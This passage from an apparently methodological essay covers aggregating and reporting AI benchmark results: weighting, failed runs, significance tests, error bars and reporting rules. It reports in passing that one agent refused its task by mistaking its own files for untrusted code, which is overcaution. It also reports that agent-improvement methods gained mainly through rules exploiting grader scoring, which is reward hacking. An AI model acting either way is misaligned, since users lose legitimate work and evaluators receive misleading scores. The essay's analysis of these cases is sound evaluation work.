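A plain average over instances gives a test with 1,000 items the same weight as a test with 100,000, while an average over all the items gives the larger test 100 times the weight. The table shows both weightings for 1GC-7RC, and a third that averages the tasks within each field first.

| Agent | Every task equal | Every field equal | Every item equal |
|---|---|---|---|
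| Opus 4.7 | 30.2% | 24.3% | 34.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3% | 23.4% | 31.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.7% | 23.3% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 22.5% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.3% | 19.3% | 30.8% |

If every item gets equal weight, Sonnet drops from second to fourth. Language modelling and tabular prediction then together have 85% of the weight, while segmentation, Sonnet's best task, has less than 1%. This is hard to defend, because it counts one character of Shakespeare as much as one photograph in which the model must label about 50,000 pixels.

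Weighting instances by size makes sense when their items are all of the same kind and the user will meet them in proportions similar to the benchmark's. If a company receives nine billing questions for every technical one, a score for its chatbot should probably reflect that. In most benchmark suites, an instance's size depends on how much data somebody happened to collect, so equal weights are the better default. They are still a choice, and they imply that every instance matters equally to the reader.

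### Near-duplicate instances

Equal weights also give extra influence to any kind of problem that appears more than once. Suppose method A gains 10 points on one dataset and 0 on another, while method B gains 4 and 7. B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If the author adds a near-copy of the first dataset, A's gains become 10, 10 and 0, and B's become 4, 4 and 7. A now has the higher average, 6.7 against 5, although the new dataset adds almost no information.

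Duplicates like this are common. VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, includes two that use the same computer-generated pictures, one for counting the objects and the other for judging how far away they are. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this gives the pictures double weight in the average. They find this especially unhelpful because models that do well on the distance task tend to do badly overall. The study by Roque and colleagues includes monthly, quarterly and yearly datasets from each of two forecasting competitions, M3 and M4.

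The usual remedy is to average related instances first and then average the group averages. In the example, this gives A an average of 10 for the duplicated datasets and 0 for the other, so B leads again by 5.5 to 5. In 1GC-7RC, two tasks are about language and two are about images, so the tasks cover five fields. Giving each field the same weight reduces Sonnet's lead over GPT 5.5 from 0.6 points to 0.1. Choosing the groups also takes judgement, so authors should define them in advance.

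### Failed runs

When a run produces no score, the author has to decide how to handle it. The next table recalculates the 1GC-7RC aggregate in three ways. The first leaves out failed runs, as Kampa and colleagues do. The second gives a failed run the baseline's score, much as Accelerate Bench counts a failure as no saving. The third gives it the score of random guessing.

| Agent | Failed runs | Left out | Baseline's score | Random guessing |
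|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 1 of 35 | 30.2% | 27.3% | 24.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 35 | 29.3% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0 of 35 | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 of 35 | 28.1% | 27.0% | 24.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 35 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |

GPT 5.5 ranks first if failed runs are penalized at all. If they are scored as random guessing, Sonnet falls to fifth, behind Kimi K2.6. The treatment of four runs out of 175 therefore decides which agent wins, and it changes the order more than leaving out any single task does. In the cancer study, the treatment of failures mattered least. The results differ probably because one failure in 1GC-7RC is a fifth of an agent's runs on a task, and some of the tasks have very large gains.

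The best way to score a failed run depends on what happened in it and what a user would do about it. In its failed run, Opus 4.7 refused to do the task. Kampa and colleagues had seen this model mistake its own files for untrusted code, and had added a note to every agent's instructions to prevent this. A user would be left with the original script, so the baseline's score is a fair substitute for the missing one.

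Sonnet's two failures were different. The trained models worked, but the scoring script couldn't load them because of their parameter names. A user could fix this in minutes, so even giving them the baseline's score seems harsh. However, other agents used the same technique and saved their models correctly, so Kampa and colleagues had good reason not to make an exception.

Leaving failures out is right for a user who notices them and tries again, but it hides the extra attempts. With three successes in five runs, Sonnet would need about 1.7 attempts on average per working language model. A table that leaves out failures should show the success rate next to the aggregate.

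### Time limits

When a run reaches its time limit, we know that the method needed longer than the limit, but not whether it would have finished a second later or never. Krupke (2025), in *Benchmarking your Model*, a chapter of an online guide to the optimization program CP-SAT, points out that avoiding this problem by dropping every instance on which some method timed out leaves only the easy instances, while dropping every method that ever timed out may leave no methods.

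Suppose two solvers each get 100 seconds per problem. Solver A solves four problems in 40, 60, 90 and 95 seconds. Solver B solves the first three in 5, 10 and 20 seconds and times out on the fourth.

| Treatment of the timeout | Solver A's average | Solver B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the fourth problem | 63.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Count it as 100 seconds | 71.3 s | 33.8 s |
| Count it as 200 seconds (PAR2) | 71.3 s | 58.8 s |
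| Count it as 1,000 seconds (PAR10) | 71.3 s | 258.8 s |

Dropping the problem makes B look more than five times as fast as A and hides that only A solved everything. Counting the timeout as 100 seconds still favors B, because B would have needed at least that long. Penalty scores count a timeout as a multiple of the time limit, twice the limit for PAR2 and ten times for PAR10.

Penalty scores keep every problem in the average and penalize failures heavily, but the factor is arbitrary, as Krupke says of the conventional ten. Here the winner changes from B to A when the factor rises above 2.5. Authors should fix the factor in advance and also report how many problems each method solved. Krupke recommends plotting the number of problems each solver has finished against time, which needs no penalty.

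The time limit can also decide which solver looks best. Krupke plots the progress of three solvers on two large problems of assigning nurses to shifts. Hexaly finds good schedules fastest but then makes little progress, CP-SAT improves steadily, and Gurobi starts slowly and makes large improvements late. On one problem, Gurobi has a poor schedule for most of the run but ends with the best possible one. An author who chose the limit after seeing these curves could make a different solver look best.

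### When a few instances are enough

Using more instances costs more money. One pass through the seven tasks of 1GC-7RC takes at most seven hours per agent. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, so one pass could take 1,800 hours. With a fixed budget, every added task means fewer repeated runs on the others.

Some instances also do little to distinguish the best methods. Dau and colleagues report that at least one method already had a perfect score on 12 of the 85 datasets in the older UCR archive. A small set of problems chosen by experts for their difficulty may be better for comparing strong methods than a large set of easy ones. Results on such a set support conclusions about hard problems of that kind, but are weaker evidence about everyday work.

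Small sets are riskier during development. Krupke expects most people to try out ideas on one to five problems that run quickly, which is fine for exploring. But someone may switch off a search strategy that seems useless on those few problems and later find that it was the only one that could solve some harder kind of problem. Krupke recommends starting the final comparison from scratch, with newly collected data and enough instances.

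An author who can run only a few instances from a large benchmark has better ways to choose them than by convenience. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) looks for small subsets that rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. One of its procedures describes each dataset by numerical features of its data, picks the most unusual dataset first, and then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen. This procedure doesn't use the models' scores, so it can't favour a particular model.

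The best selection procedure needed only five of 112 time-series classification datasets to rank 35 methods with a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking (1 would mean an identical order). The results were similar on 57 language tasks. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, careful selection was hardly better than random choice.

The average correlation typically reached 0.90 with 5 datasets for time series, between 5 and 6 for language and 15 for recommender systems. To be reasonably sure of reaching 0.90 with a single subset, an author would typically need 11 datasets for time series and 12 for language, and even 20 weren't enough for recommender systems.

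Random choice does quite well by this measure. Rankings from random subsets of 2 to 20 time-series datasets had an average correlation of about 0.92 with the full ranking, compared with 0.95 for the best procedure. High correlations are easy to get with these 35 methods because many of them are far apart in quality.

Keeping the best model in first place is harder than preserving the overall order. Gusev and Zaytsev also report the mean reciprocal rank, which normally equals 1 if the best model stays first and decreases as that model drops in the ranking. On the language tasks, the procedure that best preserved the overall order averaged about 0.44 on this measure, while random choice averaged 0.64. A subset that separates strong models from weak ones can therefore still put the wrong model first.

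## Stating uncertainty when the instances are few

An error bar shows how much a result would probably change if researchers repeated part of the experiment, so its meaning depends on which part. For example, an error bar on GPT 5.5's text-classification accuracy of 0.9318 in 1GC-7RC could mean different things.

| What the researchers redraw | Standard error | Claim that the bar supports |
|---|---|---|
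| The 7,600 news articles | 0.29 points | How well a trained classifier with this accuracy would do on similar articles |
| The agent's five runs | 0.11 points | How well the agent would do on average if it kept repeating this task |
| The seven tasks | Not calculable from one task | How well the agent would do on other machine-learning tasks |

Kampa and colleagues report only the variation between runs. This helps in judging how dependable an agent is on their seven tasks, but an agent could get almost the same score every time on all seven and still fail badly on an eighth. Liu and colleagues point out that the intervals in Accelerate Bench cover only the choice of programs. They leave out the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points for two agents that were run repeatedly.

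### How little a handful of wins can prove

The sign test is the simplest test over instances. If two methods were equally good, each instance would be like a coin toss, so we count the wins and work out how often a fair coin would give a count at least as uneven. For *n* instances without ties, of which the less successful method wins *l*, the two-sided probability is

$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{l}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}\right)$$

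| Wins | Losses | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.041 |

No result on five instances can pass the usual 5% threshold, even if the new method wins every time. With six or seven instances, the result fails if the new method loses even once.

When the instances are few, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. Suppose a method would beat its rival on 80% of all the problems we care about. With seven randomly chosen instances, it must win on all seven to reach significance, and the chance of that is only 21%. With 20 instances, 15 wins are enough, and the chance of getting at least 15 is 80%.

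The table below applies the test to Opus 4.7, which has the highest aggregate in 1GC-7RC.

| Rival | Opus 4.7's wins and losses | p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 4–3 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5–2 | 0.45 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6–1 | 0.125 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6–1 | 0.125 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7–0 | 0.016 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 7–0 | 0.016 |

Four wins to three is as even as seven instances allow, so the test gives no reason to prefer Opus 4.7 to GPT 5.5. The two clean sweeps are weaker evidence than their *p* of 0.016 suggests, because a lucky result is more likely among six comparisons than in one. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each *p* by the number of comparisons, which raises 0.016 to 0.094. With seven instances and six rivals, even a clean sweep can't show at the usual 0.05 level that Opus 4.7 beats any one of them.

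### One comparison worked in full

A paired interval uses the size of the differences, which the sign test ignores. The next table compares Opus 4.7 with GPT 5.5 using log ratios, where a positive number favours Opus. The standard errors come from the variation between runs. Each agent has five valid runs on each task, except Opus 4.7, which has four on image classification.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | GPT 5.5 | Log ratio | Standard error from runs | Log ratio in standard errors |
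|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling ↓ | 2.0863 | 2.0964 | +0.0048 | 0.0162 | +0.3 |
| Image classification ↑ | 0.6897 | 0.6638 | +0.0383 | 0.0372 | +1.0 |
| Segmentation ↑ | 0.8073 | 0.7855 | +0.0274 | 0.0228 | +1.2 |
| Graph learning ↑ | 0.7754 | 0.7783 | −0.0037 | 0.0233 | −0.2 |
| Tabular prediction ↑ | 0.9704 | 0.9724 | −0.0021 | 0.0006 | −3.3 |
| Forecasting ↓ | 0.3761 | 0.3803 | +0.0111 | 0.0053 | +2.1 |
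| Text classification ↑ | 0.9212 | 0.9318 | −0.0114 | 0.0032 | −3.5 |

The interval over tasks needs only the log ratios:

1. Average the seven log ratios, which gives 0.0092.
2. Calculate their standard deviation, dividing by six instead of seven, which gives 0.0179.
3. Divide by the square root of 7 to get the standard error of the average, 0.0068.
4. Multiply by 2.447, the 95% value of the *t* distribution for seven observations. The familiar 1.96 is for large samples, where the standard deviation is known almost exactly. The product is 0.0165.
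5. Add and subtract this from the average. The interval runs from −0.0073 to 0.0257.
6. Convert back from logarithms. Opus 4.7 is 0.9% better on average, and the interval runs from 0.7% worse to 2.6% better.

The interval includes zero, so we can't tell from these tasks which agent is better on problems of this kind. The average difference appears to be small, though, and reporting only "not significant" would leave that out.

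The interval is this narrow because the results are paired by task. Both agents gain a lot on image classification and almost nothing on forecasting, and taking the ratio on each task removes that shared variation. If we treated their gains over the baseline as two unrelated sets of seven numbers, the standard error would be 0.127, almost 19 times as large.

The calculation assumes that the log ratios are roughly normally distributed, which seven values can't confirm, and that the tasks are like a random sample of the problems the reader cares about. The second assumption is doubtful because Kampa and colleagues chose their tasks to cover different fields.

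With about five runs per agent, a difference on one task needs to be roughly 2.3 to 2.7 standard errors to pass a conventional test. In the last column of the table, only the differences on tabular prediction and text classification reach that threshold, before any correction for testing seven tasks, and GPT 5.5 wins both. Opus 4.7 has the higher average mostly because of the two vision tasks, where its leads are large but could be due to noise.

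### Why a bootstrap over seven tasks is too narrow

The bootstrap replaces the formulas with simulation. We draw seven tasks at random from the seven, allowing repeats, so one draw might contain image classification twice and leave out forecasting. We average the log ratios in that draw, repeat both steps thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the averages. For Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, the interval runs from about −0.2% to +2.2%, about a quarter narrower than the one above.

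The simulated interval is narrower because it understates the uncertainty in two ways. The redraws vary around the sample's own average, which makes their spread slightly too small, by a factor of √(6/7) here. The simulation also treats the sample's standard deviation as the true one, while the *t* value of 2.447 allows for the chance that seven tasks understate the true value. Together, the two effects shrink the interval considerably when *n* is small.

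| Instances | Approximate bootstrap width as a share of the *t* interval's width |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 7 | 74% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 100 | 98% |

Bootstrap intervals are most misleading when one method wins on every instance. If there are three instances and it wins on all of them, every resample contains only wins, so the interval can't include zero. But if the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on all three instances a quarter of the time.

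Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for large sets of questions unless the sampling or the estimate is complicated, because a simple formula gives the same answer. So the bootstrap is still useful for aggregates without a simple formula, such as an interquartile mean over 50 instances, but it can't make up for having only five instances.

### Separating instance noise from run noise

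A hierarchical model describes both kinds of chance at once. If *d* is the difference between two methods on instance *j* in run *r*, then

$$d_{jr} = \mu + u_j + e_{jr}$$

where μ is the average difference over all problems of this kind, *u* is how far instance *j* departs from that average, and *e* is the luck of one run. Let τ be the standard deviation of *u* and σ that of *e*. With *n* instances and *R* runs on each, the variance of the overall average is

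$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nR}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose that both standard deviations are 5 points.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 instances, 5 runs each | 35 | 2.07 points |
| 7 instances, 50 runs each | 350 | 1.91 points |
| 35 instances, 1 run each | 35 | 1.20 points |

Doing ten times as many runs on the same instances barely reduces the standard error, whereas spreading the original 35 runs over 35 instances cuts it by 42%. Repeated runs are still necessary to tell which instances a method really loses on.

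The simplest way to estimate τ² is to subtract the average noise variance from the observed variance between instances. For Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, the variance of the seven log ratios is 0.00032 and the average noise variance due to runs is 0.00039. The estimate is negative, so the usual practice is to set it to zero. Taken literally, this would mean that the agents' true difference is the same on all seven tasks.

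That conclusion is too strong, because most of the average noise comes from the vision and graph tasks. On forecasting and text classification, where the scores are much steadier, the differences have opposite signs. A fitted hierarchical model can use each task's noise level and give the steadier tasks more weight, but it still can't estimate τ well from seven tasks. Even without run noise, a 95% interval for a standard deviation calculated from seven values runs from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. Bayesian versions add a prior on τ, which can strongly affect the result when instances are few, so authors should state their prior and try others.

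NIST recommends considering a model of this family, the generalized linear mixed model, for questions within a benchmark. It tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They also separated inconsistency between repeated answers to the same question from variation in success between questions. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Their repeated answers were less consistent on the logic task, while their success varied more from question to question on the table task. Repeating questions should therefore help more on the logic task, and adding questions should help more on the table task.

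NIST has also drafted a broader guide to automated benchmark evaluations, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so ten such questions contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. For each group *c*, we add up how far its scores lie above or below the overall average and call the total *D*. With *n* questions in all,

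$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If the questions in a group are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel in *D*, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If a model tends to get a group's questions right or wrong together, the deviations add up and the standard error grows. If it always gets the whole group right or wrong, the group counts as a single item.

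Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the factor by which the standard error increases.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent number of unrelated questions |
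|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

When the groups are the same size, an easy substitute for the formula is to average the scores within each group and treat those averages as the data.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a group, and the software package *evalci* (2026) treats them as one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

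Comparisons between two models should be paired by question, for the same reason that ours was paired by task. Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate:

$$n = \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

In this formula, ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, σ² is the noise in each model's answers, and *K* is the number of answers per question. With plausible values and no answer noise, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. With 198 questions and noisy answers, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points with one answer per question and about 7.5 points with ten.

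Collecting extra answers to each question may be especially worthwhile in paired comparisons. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the noise that remains after pairing typically comes more from the randomness of the answers than from the choice of questions.

### When everything is significant

Ignoring groups can make a very large evaluation look far more certain than it is. In their forecasting study, Islam and Mohammed compared methods with a test that pools individual forecast errors. For the market total, the test pooled only 126 errors, and no method beat the company's baseline significantly. For individual customers, it pooled 66,068 errors, and 19 methods beat the baseline significantly, nearly all with *p* below 0.0001.

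Those 66,068 errors are not independent, because one slow month affects thousands of customers. If errors come in groups of *m* and those in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what the ordinary formula, which assumes independence, gives. The errors fall into 25 calendar months of about 2,600 errors each, so a correlation of only 0.01 within each month would make the ordinary standard error about five times too small.

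Islam and Mohammed checked their result by averaging the error differences within each month and repeating the test on the 25 monthly averages. The differences remained significant for all 19 methods, so the conclusion held in this case. They warn that it might not hold in data with smaller margins. A very large sample also makes trivial differences significant, so a reader should look at the size of the difference and its interval before the *p*-value.

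### Testing many methods on many datasets

Many researchers comparing methods over several datasets still follow Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), which recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two methods. The test ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. GPT 5.5's three wins over Opus 4.7 rank 1, 2 and 5 among the seven differences, which adds up to 8, while the ranks of Opus's four wins add up to 20. A split at least this uneven happens by chance 37.5% of the time.

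For three or more methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, followed by pairwise tests if it finds a difference. With *k* methods, *N* datasets and average ranks *R*, the Friedman statistic is

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_j\left(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

The statistic grows as the average ranks move away from (*k* + 1)/2, the value that equally good methods would all be close to. The average ranks in 1GC-7RC give 24.2, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tables if the seven agents were equally good. The Nemenyi test then gives a critical difference, the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant:

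$$CD = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

For seven methods, *q* is 2.949 at the 5% level, so the critical difference is 3.4 ranks. Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, both with an average rank of 2.00, are significantly ahead of Kimi K2.5 (5.86) and Qwen 3.6+ (6.00). None of the other 17 pairs differs significantly.

This seems a reasonable reading of the table, but the Nemenyi test often misses real differences when there are few datasets (*MARS*, 2026). García and Herrera (2008) proposed more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs of methods. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that the Nemenyi test also ignores the size of the differences, and that adding or removing a method can change its result for two others.

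Benavoli and colleagues show how severe the last problem can be. They simulated two methods on 20 datasets, with one clearly better than the other. The sign test detected the difference 94% of the time. When three much stronger methods joined the comparison, the test on average ranks detected it only 4.6% of the time. The gap in rank between the original two didn't change, but the variance in the formula became five times as large. They also object that the formula assumes all rankings are equally likely, although researchers use it only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption. The formula is also an approximation for more than ten datasets, and 1GC-7RC has seven.

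It is sound to test each pair of methods separately with the Wilcoxon or sign test and then correct for the number of pairs. The Wilcoxon test is more powerful but assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed. With only seven instances, however, the smallest possible two-sided *p* from either test is 0.016, and a Bonferroni correction for 21 pairs raises it to 0.33. With so few instances, it is better to report the paired differences with their intervals than to look for a test that gives a significant result.

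### How published margins compare with chance

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) tried to measure all the sources of chance in ordinary machine-learning experiments. They studied five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied one source of randomness at a time and retrained each model 200 times. The choice of data caused the most variance. The random starting values of a model's parameters, which researchers varied most often, generally caused less than half as much. Automatic tuning of the training settings caused about as much as the starting values.

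Bouthillier and colleagues found that much of the variance due to data came from small test sets. A model with 66% accuracy on 277 test items has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for a model with 91% accuracy on 10,000 items. They also found that the total variance was about as large as the typical published improvement, and they recommended varying as many sources of randomness as possible in every run. The ideal experiment also tunes the settings again each time. Tuning them once and varying the other sources came closer to that ideal than varying fewer sources did, and took 1/51 of the ideal experiment's computation.

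*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reached a similar conclusion about AI agents. It examined methods that improve an agent without retraining its language model, by repeatedly rewriting the agent's instructions, its notes or the program around the model and keeping the versions that score higher. Papers differ on which of these methods works best.

Zeng and colleagues first collected 171 results from the main tables of nine such papers. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads lay between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results had a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run of the improvement method.

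They then tested seven methods with six models on four agent benchmarks, though not in every combination. They ran each method at least eight times per model and benchmark and evaluated every resulting agent eight or 16 times on held-out tasks, for a total of 1,030 improvement runs and over 2.1 million test attempts. This design separates evaluation noise, the variation when the same finished agent repeats the test, from run-to-run variation, the differences between agents produced by separate runs of the same method.

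Run-to-run variation can be much larger than evaluation noise. AHE, for example, is a method that rewrites the program around the model. With the small model GPT-5.4 nano on spreadsheet tasks, its run-to-run standard deviation was 12.2 points and its evaluation noise was 1.9 points. Testing one of its finished agents 16 times would give a narrow error bar that was correct for that agent but nearly useless for predicting the score of the next agent AHE produced.

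A method that ran once and took the test once typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. For 217 of 341 pairs of methods or baselines, the difference between their averages was smaller than one standard deviation of a single-run comparison. The number of runs per method needed to detect a difference Δ with 80% probability is

$$N \ge \frac{2\times 7.85\,(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

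where τ is now the run-to-run standard deviation of one method and σ its evaluation noise. With a combined standard deviation of 4.1 points and the median lead of 3.4, this gives 23 runs.

| Benchmark | Runs per method to detect a 3.4-point lead | Chance that one run per method identifies the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 5 | 51% to 73% |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 10 | 51% to 73% |
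| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 51% to 73% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 23 | 33% |

The percentages come from a simulation with four of the methods, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The first three benchmarks share a range because Zeng and colleagues summarize them together. These results cover only variation between runs. The 23 runs would support a claim about the 53 Terminal-Bench tasks in the held-out set, but a claim about command-line work in general would also need an interval over tasks.

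Some published leads, at 10 to 40 points, were much larger than the noise. To find the causes, Zeng and colleagues read the improved instructions and added the single most promising rule to the original agent. In 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above three points, that one rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule typically exploited the scoring, for example by putting answers in the only format that the grader accepted. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. No interval or significance test would have revealed this, because the higher scores were repeatable.

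## Writing the table: reporting rules and how often they are followed

Every recalculation of the 1GC-7RC table so far has used scores that Kampa and colleagues chose to publish. Several research fields have written rules for what authors should publish with a benchmark result. These rules agree on most of the basics but conflict over whether a table should end in a single number.

### What the rules have in common

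*Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) gives twelve rules for benchmarking in parallel computing, the use of many processors on one problem. Papers often report how much faster a program runs on many processors than on one, and a slow one-processor version makes the speedup look more impressive. The first rule is therefore to state what the base case was and how fast it ran in absolute terms. Authors should also explain why they used only part of a standard benchmark, report confidence intervals for measurements that vary, and check that their data are normally distributed before assuming so.

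Heiser, who works on operating systems, makes similar demands from a reviewer's point of view. Anyone proposing a new technique has to show that it improves performance in the area of interest and doesn't make it significantly worse elsewhere. Someone who can run only part of a suite has to justify each missing program and shouldn't quote an overall figure. Heiser also explains why ratios need the raw numbers next to them. If one system has twice the overhead of another, the overheads could be 0.1% and 0.2%, which hardly anyone would notice, or tenfold and twentyfold, which would probably make both systems unusable.

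In *Benchmarking in Optimization*, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) collected good practice for benchmarking optimization algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem. They recommend dividing an experiment's report into seven labelled parts: research question, planning, task, set-up, results, observations and discussion. Keeping the observations apart from the discussion makes it easier for readers to draw different conclusions from the same results. The planning part can also include failures, such as a modification that didn't work or a test problem that proved too hard.

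Authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fill in a checklist for each paper. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reprints the checklist's guidelines on error bars. Under these guidelines, authors should provide error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

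The size of a ± value depends on what it represents. GPT 5.5's five text-classification runs in 1GC-7RC have a mean of 0.9318, with ±0.0025 as a standard deviation, ±0.0011 as a standard error and ±0.0031 as a 95% interval for the mean.

The rules differ in how much they require authors to report about variation. Heiser accepts standard deviations, or a single sentence stating that all of them were below 1% if the effect is much larger. The NeurIPS guidelines allow error bars of one standard error if the author labels them. Hoefler and Belli want confidence intervals, which require the least work from the reader.

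*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on testing language models that decide which studies belong in a literature review, recommends publishing the complete confusion matrix for every model, dataset and prompt. This matrix counts each kind of right and wrong decision, so readers can use it to calculate metrics that the authors didn't report. The paper also recommends that authors state how they score answers that don't fit any category.

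### One number or none

The sharpest disagreement is about whether the last column should give a summary score. MLPerf, a benchmark on which companies compare the speed of their machine-learning systems, has no such score. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) gives two reasons. No set of weights would suit all users, and companies may skip some tests, which makes an average less meaningful. A company may have good reasons to skip a test, because some models can't train at the scale of the largest systems and some processors are built for only a few applications.

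*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), on the speed of trained models, contrasts its rule, which lets submitters choose their tasks, with that of SPEC CPU, which requires results for every program. SPEC's rule makes sense for a general-purpose processor, which has to run anything, but a system designed for vision may never have to translate a sentence.

AlgoPerf, a competition between algorithms for training neural networks, gives each algorithm a single score. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which sets out the competition's design, says that raw training times are useful to someone who cares about one kind of problem but are "too detailed in most situations". *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes the score as the area under an algorithm's performance profile, scaled so that an algorithm that beats all its competitors on every problem gets 1.

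| Rule set | Single number? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heiser | Yes, the geometric mean | Only if the whole suite ran |
| Hoefler and Belli | Yes, but of times or rates | Geometric mean of ratios only if the times or rates aren't available |
| MLPerf | No | Weights are subjective, and companies skip tests |
| AlgoPerf | Yes, the area under the performance profile | Raw times are too detailed for most purposes |

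MLPerf's second reason and Heiser's condition are the same objection, that an average is hard to interpret when different methods ran different tests. In 1GC-7RC every agent attempted every task, so this objection applies only to the six failed runs. The objection to weights still applies, because equal weights suit only a reader who cares equally about all seven tasks.

People still want a summary when a table leaves it out. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* itself reports that the best results for 16-chip systems improved by an average of 1.3× between two rounds, without naming the kind of average. Its text also gives 5.5× as the average increase in the number of chips behind the fastest results, but the chart caption gives 5.5× as the largest increase. A published formula would have let readers easily check which was right.

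AlgoPerf's score, like any performance profile, depends on who else took part, so a score of 0.8 in one competition can't be compared with 0.8 in the next, although one purpose of the scores is to track progress from year to year.

An aggregate seems worth printing when every method attempted every instance, as long as the formula and the individual results are next to it. Otherwise MLPerf's policy of not giving one is better. The rules agree that the geometric mean is the right one for 1GC-7RC. Its seven metrics have no common unit, so their scores can't be added up, and in that case Heiser prefers the geometric mean and Hoefler and Belli accept it as a last resort. The published aggregate is an arithmetic mean of normalized scores, which Heiser lists as a benchmarking crime. Switching to the geometric mean of the ratios puts GPT 5.5 ahead of Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6+ ahead of Kimi K2.5,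 but both changes come from how the published formula treats lower-is-better metrics, not from the kind of mean.

### A procedure for one table

Combined with the results of the earlier sections, the rules lead to the following procedure.

1. Print every method's raw score on every instance, and the baseline's score in the same units. Mark each metric with an arrow that shows whether higher or lower is better.
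2. State the number of instances, the number of items in each, and the number of runs for each method and for the baseline. Count the failed runs and explain how the averages treat them. Say whether the scores come from validation data, which developers may use while they work, or from held-out test data.
3. Name the version of each model and of the program around it, the hardware and the dates of the runs.
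4. If there is an aggregate, give its formula, the kind of mean and the weights. This can take one sentence. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Residual Quantization*, a paper on compressing language models, define theirs as the macro-average accuracy over five named tasks, which means that every task has the same weight.
5. Count wins, ties and losses against the baseline, and fix the threshold for a tie in advance. Luo and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.1 points as ties, following common practice for their tasks. A conventional threshold like this makes the count clear, but it doesn't show whether a lead of 0.2 points would survive a repeat of the experiment.
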